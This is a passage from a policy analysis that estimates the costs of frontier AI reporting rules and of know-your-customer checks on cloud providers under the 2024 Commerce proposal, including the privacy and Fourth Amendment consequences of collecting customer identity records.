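The extra cost is smaller still if companies would have done some of the work anyway. Winter and Bullock note that the state laws essentially require documents similar to those frontier developers already published voluntarily. The three laws also overlap so much that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A developer can reuse most of one framework in all three states but must still track three sets of forms and deadlines.

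### What it costs to reach a threshold

A developer has to buy a great deal of computing power before any of these duties apply. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69.4 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million.

Lowering the threshold proportionally reduces the cost of a run that just meets it, but not the time needed to fill in a form. The last column of this table prices the 333 hours that the trade associations derived from the 2024 proposal at $395 an hour and compares the total with the cost of the run.

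| Threshold (FLOP) | Where governments have used it | Chip-hours | Price of compute | Reporting cost as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2024 proposal, California, New York | 69.4 million | $139 million | 0.1% |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | 0.9% |
| 10^23 | Biological models, under Biden's order | 69,400 | $139,000 | 95% |

The table's prices leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a company that trains a model at the threshold spends more than the table shows. But the compute counted toward the threshold may come from more than one run. California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

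The bottom row would have affected universities. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, for fear that they could help someone design a pathogen. A laboratory could reach it by renting 100 chips for 29 days, which a good research grant could pay for. The Bureau's definition of a company could include academic institutions and research centres, so universities would not have been exempt.

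The Bureau planned a separate survey for biological models and did not say how long it would take. If completing it took 333 hours, it would add about 14 per cent to the cost of the smallest covered project at the blended wage of $56.40, and would nearly double that cost at the contractor rate. The survey could therefore be a serious nuisance to a biology department, though OpenAI would hardly notice it. The threshold for biological models lapsed with the order, and neither California nor New York has replaced it.

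### Cheaper computing brings in more developers

A threshold fixed in FLOP gets cheaper to reach every year. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the $139 million run will cost about $69 million in two years, $35 million in four and $4.3 million in ten. A law written for a few very rich companies could eventually apply to ordinary software firms.

Developers are also spending more, so the number of covered models should grow faster than it would from falling compute prices alone. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 per cent confidence intervals).

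The burden will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can use the same compliance staff for ten of them. The cost rises mainly when more companies come under the rule. If 50 companies were covered by a rule like the 2024 proposal and each paid the cryptocurrency executive's upper figure of $815,500, the total would be about $41 million a year. That is still modest for the industry, but it would no longer fall only on the largest companies.

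Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. For a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. This would keep the burden steady, but a model could stop being covered without becoming less dangerous.

A threshold in dollars has the opposite problem from one in FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so a dollar threshold spares small developers but also exempts more powerful models.

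Winter and Bullock argue that the dollar test would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. At the prices used above, that buys about 4×10^24 FLOP, so the run would probably have been below the EU's threshold as well. Better algorithms can thus weaken a compute threshold, lowering e in the break-even formula, while falling prices make the threshold apply to more companies, raising C.

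Updating the thresholds regularly would help. The Commerce Department expected to revise its own as technology advanced, and New York's regulator can issue new rules. California relies on recommendations to the legislature, which is slower. But companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that officials can easily raise or lower is harder to plan around.

### Modified models, open weights and legal doubt

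Few AI companies train a large model from scratch, and many adapt an existing one instead. A reporting law can burden these companies if they cannot tell whether the adapted version counts as a new model. Winter and Bullock say this is often unclear under the EU's AI Act.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set a rule of thumb that a company modifying a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, a third of the computing power would cost about $4.6 million. Most startups spend far less than that on fine-tuning, so their main expense is likely to be legal advice confirming that the duties do not apply to them. Some doubt remains because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

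Reporting rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 2024 proposal would have required developers to report who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they were protected. The Center for Data Innovation objected that collaborative projects often have no clear owner, and that many contributors work informally or in different countries. It feared that central reporting would discourage contributors from taking part.

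This worry seems overstated for general-purpose models at 10^26 FLOP. An informal group of volunteers is unlikely to have $139 million worth of computing power, and whoever pays for it is an obvious choice to file the report. The worry is much more reasonable at 10^23 FLOP, where several university laboratories without compliance departments might share the work.

The Center would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do, which would track danger better than compute thresholds do. But a developer can estimate a model's training compute with simple arithmetic before training starts. The developer has to build and test the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability, so such a threshold could impose testing costs on many developers who turn out to be exempt.

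It is not always clear which FLOP count toward a threshold. The Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and CCIA asked for a list of activities that would not count. For example, it is unclear whether a developer should include the computing power it uses to generate artificial training data. This matters only to developers near the threshold, but they may have to pay for advice to find out whether they must report.

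American developers also don't know how long the state laws will last. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that California's and New York's could be prime targets. If a court or Congress overrides them, companies will have paid to set up procedures they no longer need.

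### Staying just below the line

There is little direct evidence on whether reporting duties deter AI startups or academics. The trade associations described burdens without measuring them, and most of the laws are too new to have a track record. The Bureau certified that its proposal would not significantly affect small businesses, but it based this on the price of computing power rather than on a study of small developers.

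The best available comparison comes from French labour law. Many regulations there begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) matched administrative records on French companies to their patents to test whether this threshold discouraged invention.

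Larger companies are generally more likely to patent something, but the share that did so fell sharply just below 50 employees. To check whether this was a coincidence, the economists looked at what happened when demand for a company's exports rose for reasons outside its control. Companies usually responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as would be expected if they were reluctant to grow.

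The economists then fitted a model of economic growth to the data. They estimated that the regulations acted like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5 per cent. Most of the loss was in incremental improvements rather than radical inventions. The drop below the threshold is visible in the data, but the economy-wide figure depends on the growth model being roughly right.

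Applying the 5 per cent to AI would be a mistake. Almost every growing French company has to pass 50 employees, and the duties last as long as it stays above that size. Very few AI companies will ever train a model at 10^26 FLOP, and those that do can afford to comply with the reporting duties.

A developer planning a run slightly above 10^26 could stop slightly below it and lose little capability. But one planning a run of 3×10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its computing power, worth about $278 million, to avoid duties that might cost $1 million. Companies have even less reason to stay under the revenue threshold, since few would turn down millions in sales to avoid writing a safety framework. Avoidance should therefore be common only near the compute threshold, where it costs the economy little but deprives the government of some reports.

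The French result is more worrying for low thresholds, where the paperwork is large relative to the project. A biology laboratory planning a $150,000 training run could cut it to $138,000 and avoid reporting under a 10^23 rule. It might choose a smaller model, or drop the project because nobody wanted to handle the forms. None of this would appear in an official count of compliance hours, because the laboratory would never have filed a report.

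## What identity checks would cost cloud providers

Know-your-customer rules fall on cloud providers. Unlike reporting duties, which fall on the few companies that train very large models, these rules can affect anyone who rents a server, including people who will never train a model. The US government has published one detailed estimate of what such a rule would cost providers, ranging from $276,633 to $171.7 million a year.

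The upper figure is about 620 times the lower one, so the range alone is not very informative. The calculations behind it are more useful because they separate the fairly predictable costs from those that depend on how officials write the rule.

### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The estimate appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January of that year. The proposal was based on two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed in January 2021, was meant to help investigators trace foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others. The second, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, added duties concerning AI training and foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and rent it to their own customers.

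A provider would first have had to work out which of its customers were foreign. If a customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 per cent. Once the provider had verified that the customer and all the owners were American, it would have had nothing more to do. Otherwise it would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and similar information, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

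Each provider would have had to set out its procedures in a written customer identification programme, including what it would do about people it could not identify. Every year it would have had to certify to the Commerce Department that the programme was up to date. In the same certification, it would have had to report how many foreign accounts remained unverified and when it would close them if they stayed unverified.

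Providers would also have had to police their foreign resellers. Each reseller would have needed its own programme, and the provider would have had ten days to give the Department a copy on request. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The last duty was to file a report within 15 days if a provider knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with hacking. The report would cover the customer's identity, the dates and estimated number of operations of the training run, and the security of the model's weights. The Department planned to decide later how large a model had to be to require a report.

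The definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include free trials, proxy services, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to the people reading them. A provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the customer checks, but not from the AI reports.

### Rebuilding the official estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the work into seven tasks and estimated the hours each would take. It valued an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, both double the average wage to allow for benefits and overheads. It spread one-off costs over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate.

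| Task | Work per firm | Lower estimate, all firms | Upper estimate, all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing the programme | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | 100 to 1,000 a year, 20 minutes each | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | 36 to 312 hours a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying the programme | 13 to 29 hours a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
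| Educating foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | 28 to 80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| **Total per year** | | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** |

The lower estimate covers 20 firms, because the Bureau counted 25 main providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had a suitable programme. The upper estimate covers 1,837 firms, the same 25 plus every telecommunications reseller in the United States. The Bureau acknowledged that most of those resellers probably do not sell cloud services, but it had no data on how many do.

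The average cost per firm is about $13,800 in the lower estimate and $93,500 in the upper, a difference of a factor of 6.8. The number of firms differs by a factor of 92, so most of the 620-fold spread between the totals comes from uncertainty about how many firms would have to comply.

It could be wider still. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association for cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, argued that the Bureau had picked the wrong industry category. The one that best fits the proposal's definition, covering computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, has more than 17,000 firms. Combining the three possible numbers of firms with the two average costs gives these annual totals:

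| Firms that must comply | At $13,800 each | At $93,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.28 million | $1.9 million |
| 1,837 | $25 million | $172 million |
| 17,000 | $235 million | $1.6 billion |

The bottom row is probably far too high, since many companies in that category would not count as cloud providers under any sensible reading. But a clearer definition would limit the cost more than a shorter form would.

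Some of the Bureau's assumptions look odd. In both estimates, updating the written programme costs more than checking the customers. The upper estimate includes three updates a year, and the two that are off schedule account for $48.5 million of the total. The allowance of 100 to 1,000 new foreign accounts per provider also seems low for the largest companies, since the Bureau observed that four providers dominate the market. A provider that opened a million such accounts a year would pay $39 million at the Bureau's price of $39 per check. It would probably automate most of the work, which would make each check cheaper but cost more to set up.

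The Bureau put the government's own expenses at $409,200 a year, about the cost of two full-time officials. But the formula printed beside that figure (500 notifications, with two officials spending ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) gives about $1 million.

Only a small part of the estimated cost is for AI safety. The customer checks came from the 2021 order, which was about hacking. Biden's order added the duties in the last two rows of the first table. Those rows come to about $39,000 in the lower estimate and $18 million in the upper, or between 10 and 14 per cent of the total. Some of that work is aimed at ordinary hackers who rent through foreign resellers.

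### Costs missing from the tables

The Bureau estimated the cost of the staff time needed to write and run a programme, but not the cost of the engineering. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that most sign-up systems collect only what a provider needs for billing. To verify documents, a provider would have to hire a specialist vendor, rebuild its sign-up process around the vendor's software and set up secure storage for the records. One of the Coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million.

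Spread over ten years by the Bureau's method, $1 million is about $133,000 a year, which is more than the average total cost per firm in the upper estimate. If every firm paid that instead of the Bureau's $9,440 for writing a programme, the lower estimate would rise to about $2.9 million a year and the upper to about $414 million. The $1 million figure is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed company with an interest in defeating the rule. Still, it seems more realistic than assuming that a manager could design a new identity system in two weeks and that building it would take no further work.

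The Bureau also left out foreign resellers' own costs because they would fall on foreign companies. It expected resellers to comply but could not estimate how many there were. A worldwide total would have to include their costs.

The Bureau estimated the cost of checking new accounts only. Yet providers would also have had to list every existing foreign account they had not verified, with a timetable for checking or closing it. For a provider with many customers, clearing that backlog could easily take more work than checking the first year's new customers.

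Providers also lose profit when identity checks drive customers away. Suppose, using invented figures, that checks drive away 5 per cent of foreign sign-ups and that each lost customer would have brought in $1,000 of profit. The provider would lose an average of $50 per foreign sign-up, more than the $39 it spends on the check. The Coalition expects some people to abandon the purchase, give false details or choose a provider outside the United States, partly because they value their privacy. It gives no figure for any of these responses, and the Bureau made no estimate.

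When a customer switches to a European cloud, profit mostly moves from America to Europe, but when a customer drops the project, its value is lost altogether. Large companies may be the most likely to switch, because they would have to disclose their owners and keep that information current. The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts from an entire country if many hackers operated there. Some companies had earlier warned the Department that the mere threat of such restrictions would push customers towards foreign providers.

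Identity checks can also delay customers. At present, a customer can usually open a cloud account with an email address and a means of payment, without an employee reviewing it. If an application waits overnight for a 20-minute check, which costs the provider $39, the customer loses a day. The proposal would have let providers allow restricted use of an account during a check, which would have helped in some cases.

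Estimating the total cost requires a guess about how many firms would have been covered. For 300 firms, the Bureau's higher cost per firm plus the Coalition's engineering figure comes to about $68 million a year, not counting lost customers. The expense would be serious for small providers but minor for the industry as a whole.

The Bureau lacked the data to put a dollar value on the cybercrime its rule would prevent. Preventing one ransomware attack a year might offset the lower cost estimate, but offsetting the upper one would require preventing a great many. The Coalition cites a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. Attackers can sign up with stolen identities, take over honest customers' accounts or move to uncooperative providers abroad. The committee's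 members come largely from industry, so it is not neutral, but its reasons are plausible. Without better evidence of a co-benefit, it would be hard to call the broad rule no-regret.

### What banks pay

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, and their costs are much higher than the Bureau's estimates for cloud providers. The Coalition cites a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks reported that each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At $500 per check, the upper estimate for checking new cloud customers would rise from $71.5 million to about $919 million.

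The survey is probably a poor guide to how much work it takes to check a new cloud customer. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff working on customer checks, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. A bank with 1,000 such staff and 4,000 reviews a month would complete four reviews per employee. That is a reasonable pace for investigating a corporation with subsidiaries in several countries, but checking a web developer who rents one server should take much less work.

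Banks also have duties that the cloud proposal mostly lacked, such as monitoring transactions for signs of money laundering and reporting suspicious ones to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. This is about 237 times the Bureau's upper estimate, but it includes the cost of those duties. The $40.7 billion estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

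The cost of a customer check depends on how regulators treat a company that gets one wrong, as well as on the text of the rule. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

By the Coalition's reading, a provider could have faced civil liability of up to $250,000 per violation under the cloud proposal. The rule required a "reasonable belief" about who a customer was but did not specify how much checking would be enough. The Coalition expected cautious providers to demand documents from everyone, including Americans. It asked for safe harbours, specified steps that protect a company from penalties if it takes them. Safe harbours seem a good idea whatever one thinks of the rest of the rule, because they would remove a cost that adds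 little protection.

### Checking only the largest buyers

Most of these costs arise because the proposal covered so many customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Three months before it appeared, Egan and Heim recommended thorough checks only for customers whose total computing use exceeds a high threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million.

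A provider could apply this threshold using its billing records. It charges for AI chips by the hour and knows how fast each type of chip is, so it can estimate the number of operations from a customer's bill without looking at their data or code. Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The provider would carry out the full check before the customer crossed it, or cut off access.

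Providers would know about most large customers in advance, because anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. The provider may already investigate whether such a buyer can pay. The check would be more demanding than the one in the 2024 proposal, covering directors, senior managers and the purpose of the work as well as the owners. But a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars should have that information ready, since its bank will have asked for much of it.

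Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that their threshold would cover only a handful of models. There are more now, and Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each developer trains three of those models, which is a guess, there will be roughly 15 to 49 developers. Some of the largest, such as Google, train in their own data centres, which leaves perhaps 10 to 40 cloud customers. The forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP is 103 to 306, which would mean 34 to 102 developers on the same assumption. These numbers would be higher if many companies trained only one model.

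A list drawn from billing records would also include some customers who are not training anything. A provider can count chip-hours, but it cannot easily tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one for the public. About 7,900 H100s running for a year use as many chip-hours as a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a popular AI service could need more than that. The list might therefore grow to a few hundred names, most of which the provider already knows well.

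Even so, the cost would be small. Reviewing 500 customers a year at $4,500 each, the top of the banks' range, would cost $2.25 million. For a customer spending $139 million to rent chips, the price of a 10^26 run, the review would add about 0.003 per cent to the bill. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had called for such checks, which is some evidence that a provider of its size could bear the burden.

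The narrow design has two weaknesses. The first is that a developer could evade the checks by dividing its work among several accounts or providers, much as bank customers have split up deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Providers could catch some of this by comparing records, but American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. Splitting up a training run also makes it less efficient, because training works best on a large cluster of closely connected chips.

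The second weakness is that the design does almost nothing about ordinary cybercrime, because a hacker who rents one server would never come near the threshold. The main co-benefit therefore disappears along with most of the expense. Egan and Heim suggest adding light checks for all cloud customers under the 2021 order. That might recover some of the benefit, but it would bring back much of the cost in the Bureau's tables. Without those checks, the design is better described as low-regret than no-regret.

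### From customer checks to export controls

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the requirements covering AI training and foreign resellers lost their main legal basis, but the 2021 order stayed in place. Since then, policymakers in Washington have shifted their attention from identifying hackers to stopping Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot legally buy.

IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Providers would spend only what they chose to, so the gross premium would be close to zero. The protection might also be slight, because a provider that knows little about its customers has little to report.

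The Commerce Department took a stronger step in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using chips in a third country over the internet.

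The rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule also covers some activities of foreign data centres.

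This approach puts the burden on chip sellers and data-centre operators abroad, and spares the small American web hosts the Coalition was worried about. Operators will probably still have to do some customer checks, because it is hard to show that no restricted company is using their chips without knowing who their customers are. But the government has justified the rule as a way to protect American technology from rivals, so most of its cost probably shouldn't be counted in the premium for AI safety.

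## What identity checks would cost in privacy and civil liberties

The Commerce Department's cost estimate for cloud identity checks included the hours that providers' staff would spend, but not what customers would lose by handing over their information. The Department never finished the rule, so the best evidence about those losses comes from banks and websites that already check identities.

### The file on each customer

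For every foreign customer, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted providers to obtain at least:

- a full legal name or, for a company, every name under which it does business;
- a street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet (IP) addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access;
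- the same details for each beneficial owner, if the customer is a company.

The two-year retention period would start only when the account closed or fell out of use, so a customer who rented a server for ten years would have access records up to twelve years old on file. These records show when a person works and roughly where.

The Bureau did show some restraint. It chose not to require national identification numbers, told providers to protect the files with methods such as encryption, and let them keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy.

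### Why Americans would have to prove it

The proposed rule was aimed at foreigners, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking, because a hacker abroad would claim to be American. The proposal therefore required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who made that claim. Once a provider had confirmed it, the other duties no longer applied, but by then the customer would already have handed over evidence to support it.

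The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group that supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers, considered which documents could prove that someone is a US person. It ruled out a driving licence, because foreign visitors can get one, which left a passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. This list may be too strict, since the proposal also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. But location is hard to prove over the internet, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Minsk appear to be in Ohio.

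The Center also expected many providers facing penalties to keep copies of Americans' documents as proof that they had checked customers' identities, and it asked the Department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly. CCIA (2024) argued that the Department had no legal authority to make providers collect and keep information about transactions that involve only US persons.

How many Americans identity checks would affect depends on what counts as a cloud service. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, warned that a loose reading would cover blogging platforms, online storage and VPNs, so that people would in effect need a licence to use the internet. That is rhetoric, and no sensible regulator would require identification from every blogger. But the Bureau had chosen what it called an "expansive definition", and the Coalition was right that cautious companies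 would apply it broadly.

### Stolen identity records

A company that has to collect proof of identity ends up with records worth stealing. The Center for Democracy & Technology predicted that these records would attract some of the same attackers the rule was meant to stop. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human-rights groups, made the same prediction in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). Neither group offered evidence of breaches, but there have since been breaches in other industries.

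Laws against money laundering require Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to check its customers' identities. In May 2025 it disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy the records of about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. The criminals then posed as Coinbase and tricked some customers into sending them money. Encryption does little to prevent this kind of theft, because the staff who copy the records have permission to see them.

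Online age checks have produced a similar case. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in disputes about their age. Nobody can replace a date of birth the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

Cloud providers already hold customers' email addresses and payment details, so an identity-check rule would add only the privacy exposure from collecting identity documents and owners' details and from storing data for longer. Providers could reduce this exposure by deleting documents after checking them, or by accepting digital credentials that prove a fact such as residence without revealing a name.

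### Government access without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search anything in which a person reasonably expects privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a business. The government can then demand the information from the business with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval and requires much less justification than a warrant.

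The doctrine's main banking case is the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *United States v. Miller*. Investigators in an untaxed-whiskey case had used subpoenas to get copies of Miller's cheques and other records from two banks, which kept them because the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required it. The Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, so the government could get them without a warrant. A cloud identity rule would create another set of records of this kind.

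In 1978, Congress gave bank customers a right to challenge government demands for their records. A law review article on the statute, *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978*, concluded that a purely procedural right did not protect customers adequately.

A recent case applied the doctrine on a larger scale. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, obtained three years of transaction records on more than 14,000 Coinbase customers without a warrant, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). One customer, James Harper, sued. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the IRS in 2024. The judges saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in information Harper had voluntarily shared with Coinbase, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025 (Farrell, *Justices Let Stand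 IRS' Summons For Coinbase User's Info*, 2025).

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held six to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, even if it covers only two hours. The Court distinguished such data from "telephone numbers and bank records", which the doctrine still covers. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) that courts will tend to protect material that users regard as their own or that reveals their personal activities. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says there is serious doubt about whether the doctrine can survive for digital information.

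On WilmerHale's reading, the Constitution probably protects the files a customer stores on a rented server, but not the customer's name, address and card number. Access records are harder to classify because they reveal something about a person's movements, though far less than a phone that logs its position to within 20 metres every two minutes.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 fills part of the gap. It forbids cloud companies to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions such as an imminent danger to life. This protection is weaker than a warrant requirement, but officials still have to ask for particular records and have some legal basis for doing so.

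The 2024 proposal would have skipped that step for AI, because providers would have automatically reported foreign customers' training runs to the Commerce Department. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that this appears to conflict with the Act. The Act is newer and more specific than the emergency-powers law behind the proposal, so on ordinary legal principles that law doesn't override it. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, so neither is a natural opponent of government access to data.

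Their objection is strong, and the Department did not answer it in its notice. It is also awkward for supporters of compute governance, because it applies to the AI reports that even a very narrow rule might require. Congress could solve the problem by writing an exception into the Act. The government could also ask developers for the information directly, but it has little power over foreign developers. The Center for Democracy & Technology acknowledges that the record-keeping duties do not raise the same difficulty.

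### Uses nobody mentioned at sign-up

Once a company has collected identity files for one purpose, using them for another takes little extra effort. Coinbase collected them to comply with money-laundering rules, and the IRS wanted them to find unpaid tax. The agency's original demand included "know-your-customer due diligence", according to the First Circuit's opinion in *Harper v. Werfel*. A court later narrowed the demand, but the IRS still received names, birth dates and addresses along with transaction records.

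Collecting unpaid tax is a legitimate aim, and a supporter of identity checks could fairly count the revenue as a transfer from evaders to the treasury. But the IRS's demand covered thousands of customers it had not individually accused of anything. According to Thomson Reuters, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Supreme Court that governments use the third-party doctrine to get around the warrant requirement.

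Companies also reuse data. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty because it had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them for advertising. The cloud proposal would have limited access to employees who needed the records and barred sharing with outsiders unless it was lawful, a broad exception that includes complying with any valid subpoena.

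### People who need anonymity or lack papers

Identity checks can also do harm even if nobody steals or misuses the records, because some people will avoid services that require them. An exiled opposition group that rents an American server would have to name the people who control it. Its members may not want such a list to exist, even if they trust the provider today. The Center for Democracy & Technology mentions journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad, and the Global Network Initiative fears for civil society organisations and marginalised people around the world. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) describes the rule as a threat to free speech online.

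Others would be willing to identify themselves but unable to complete the form. The proposal asked foreign individuals for a residential or business street address, and the only substitute it listed was a US military post office box. A refugee in temporary housing might have neither. Providers would have needed a procedure for legitimate customers who failed the checks, which would help people with the time and confidence to use it.

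South Korea tried something similar nationally in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement the following year. It found no clear fall in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that people without a Korean registration number could not take part.

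Identity checks on cloud customers would probably have a milder effect on speech than identity checks on commenters, because renting a server is less directly a form of speech than posting a comment. But almost every website needs someone to rent a server, including websites that publish leaked documents. No study has measured how many such customers identity checks would deter, and one would be difficult to do because people who want to stay anonymous tend not to answer surveys.

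### Would a high threshold spare ordinary people?

Sastry and colleagues reply to most of these objections by proposing that governments confine compute governance to industrial quantities of computing power and leave consumers alone. This would greatly reduce the number of people checked. The Bureau's upper cost estimate implied about 1.8 million identity checks a year on foreign customers alone. If a rule covered only 500 very large customers, and each had to identify 20 owners, directors and managers, it would affect 10,000 people, many of them executives whose names already appear in company registers.

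Whether universities and small firms would face identity checks depends on the threshold. Hardly any could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At a threshold of 10^25, a university that rents chips through one shared account could qualify by running about 790 H100s for a year, even if the chips served hundreds of small projects. The intrusion would be minor if the provider had to identify only the university's officers, but larger if it had to identify every researcher. At 10^23, the checks would apply to ordinary laboratories.

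A more serious concern is that a high threshold might not stay high. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure the government set in the early 1970s, when it was worth more than $75,000 in today's money. In 2025 the Treasury temporarily lowered the threshold to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border. South Korea first applied its identity-check rule to websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, then extended it within two years to those with 100,000. Even if a FLOP threshold stayed the same, more customers would cross it as computing got cheaper.

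Changes in how AI improves add to the pressure for closer monitoring. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that improvements increasingly come from running a model for longer or connecting it to better tools, rather than from training a bigger one. A rule that covers only large training runs would miss these gains. They therefore discuss having cloud providers watch for suspicious patterns of computing use and inspect some of what customers run. In one of their examples, a suspicious pattern could justify opening a customer's raw logs, which would be far more intrusive than asking for a name.

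Goemans and colleagues want any such monitoring to preserve privacy, and they question whether it would be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale. They also report that others have judged customer checks by cloud providers to be incompatible with privacy rules. This seems too sweeping, since European banks check identities under the EU's strict data protection law. But under that law, an American regulation does not automatically justify keeping Europeans' data, and the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the proposed retention rules were inconsistent with the law.

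A narrow rule won't necessarily expand. Some compute rules have lapsed, and a law could make expansion harder by allowing only the legislature to lower the threshold. But supporters of a narrow rule should still count the risk of expansion among its drawbacks.

### Putting a value on privacy

Privacy has no market price. Leaving it out of the gross premium would treat it as worthless, but any figure assigned to it needs a good deal of explanation.

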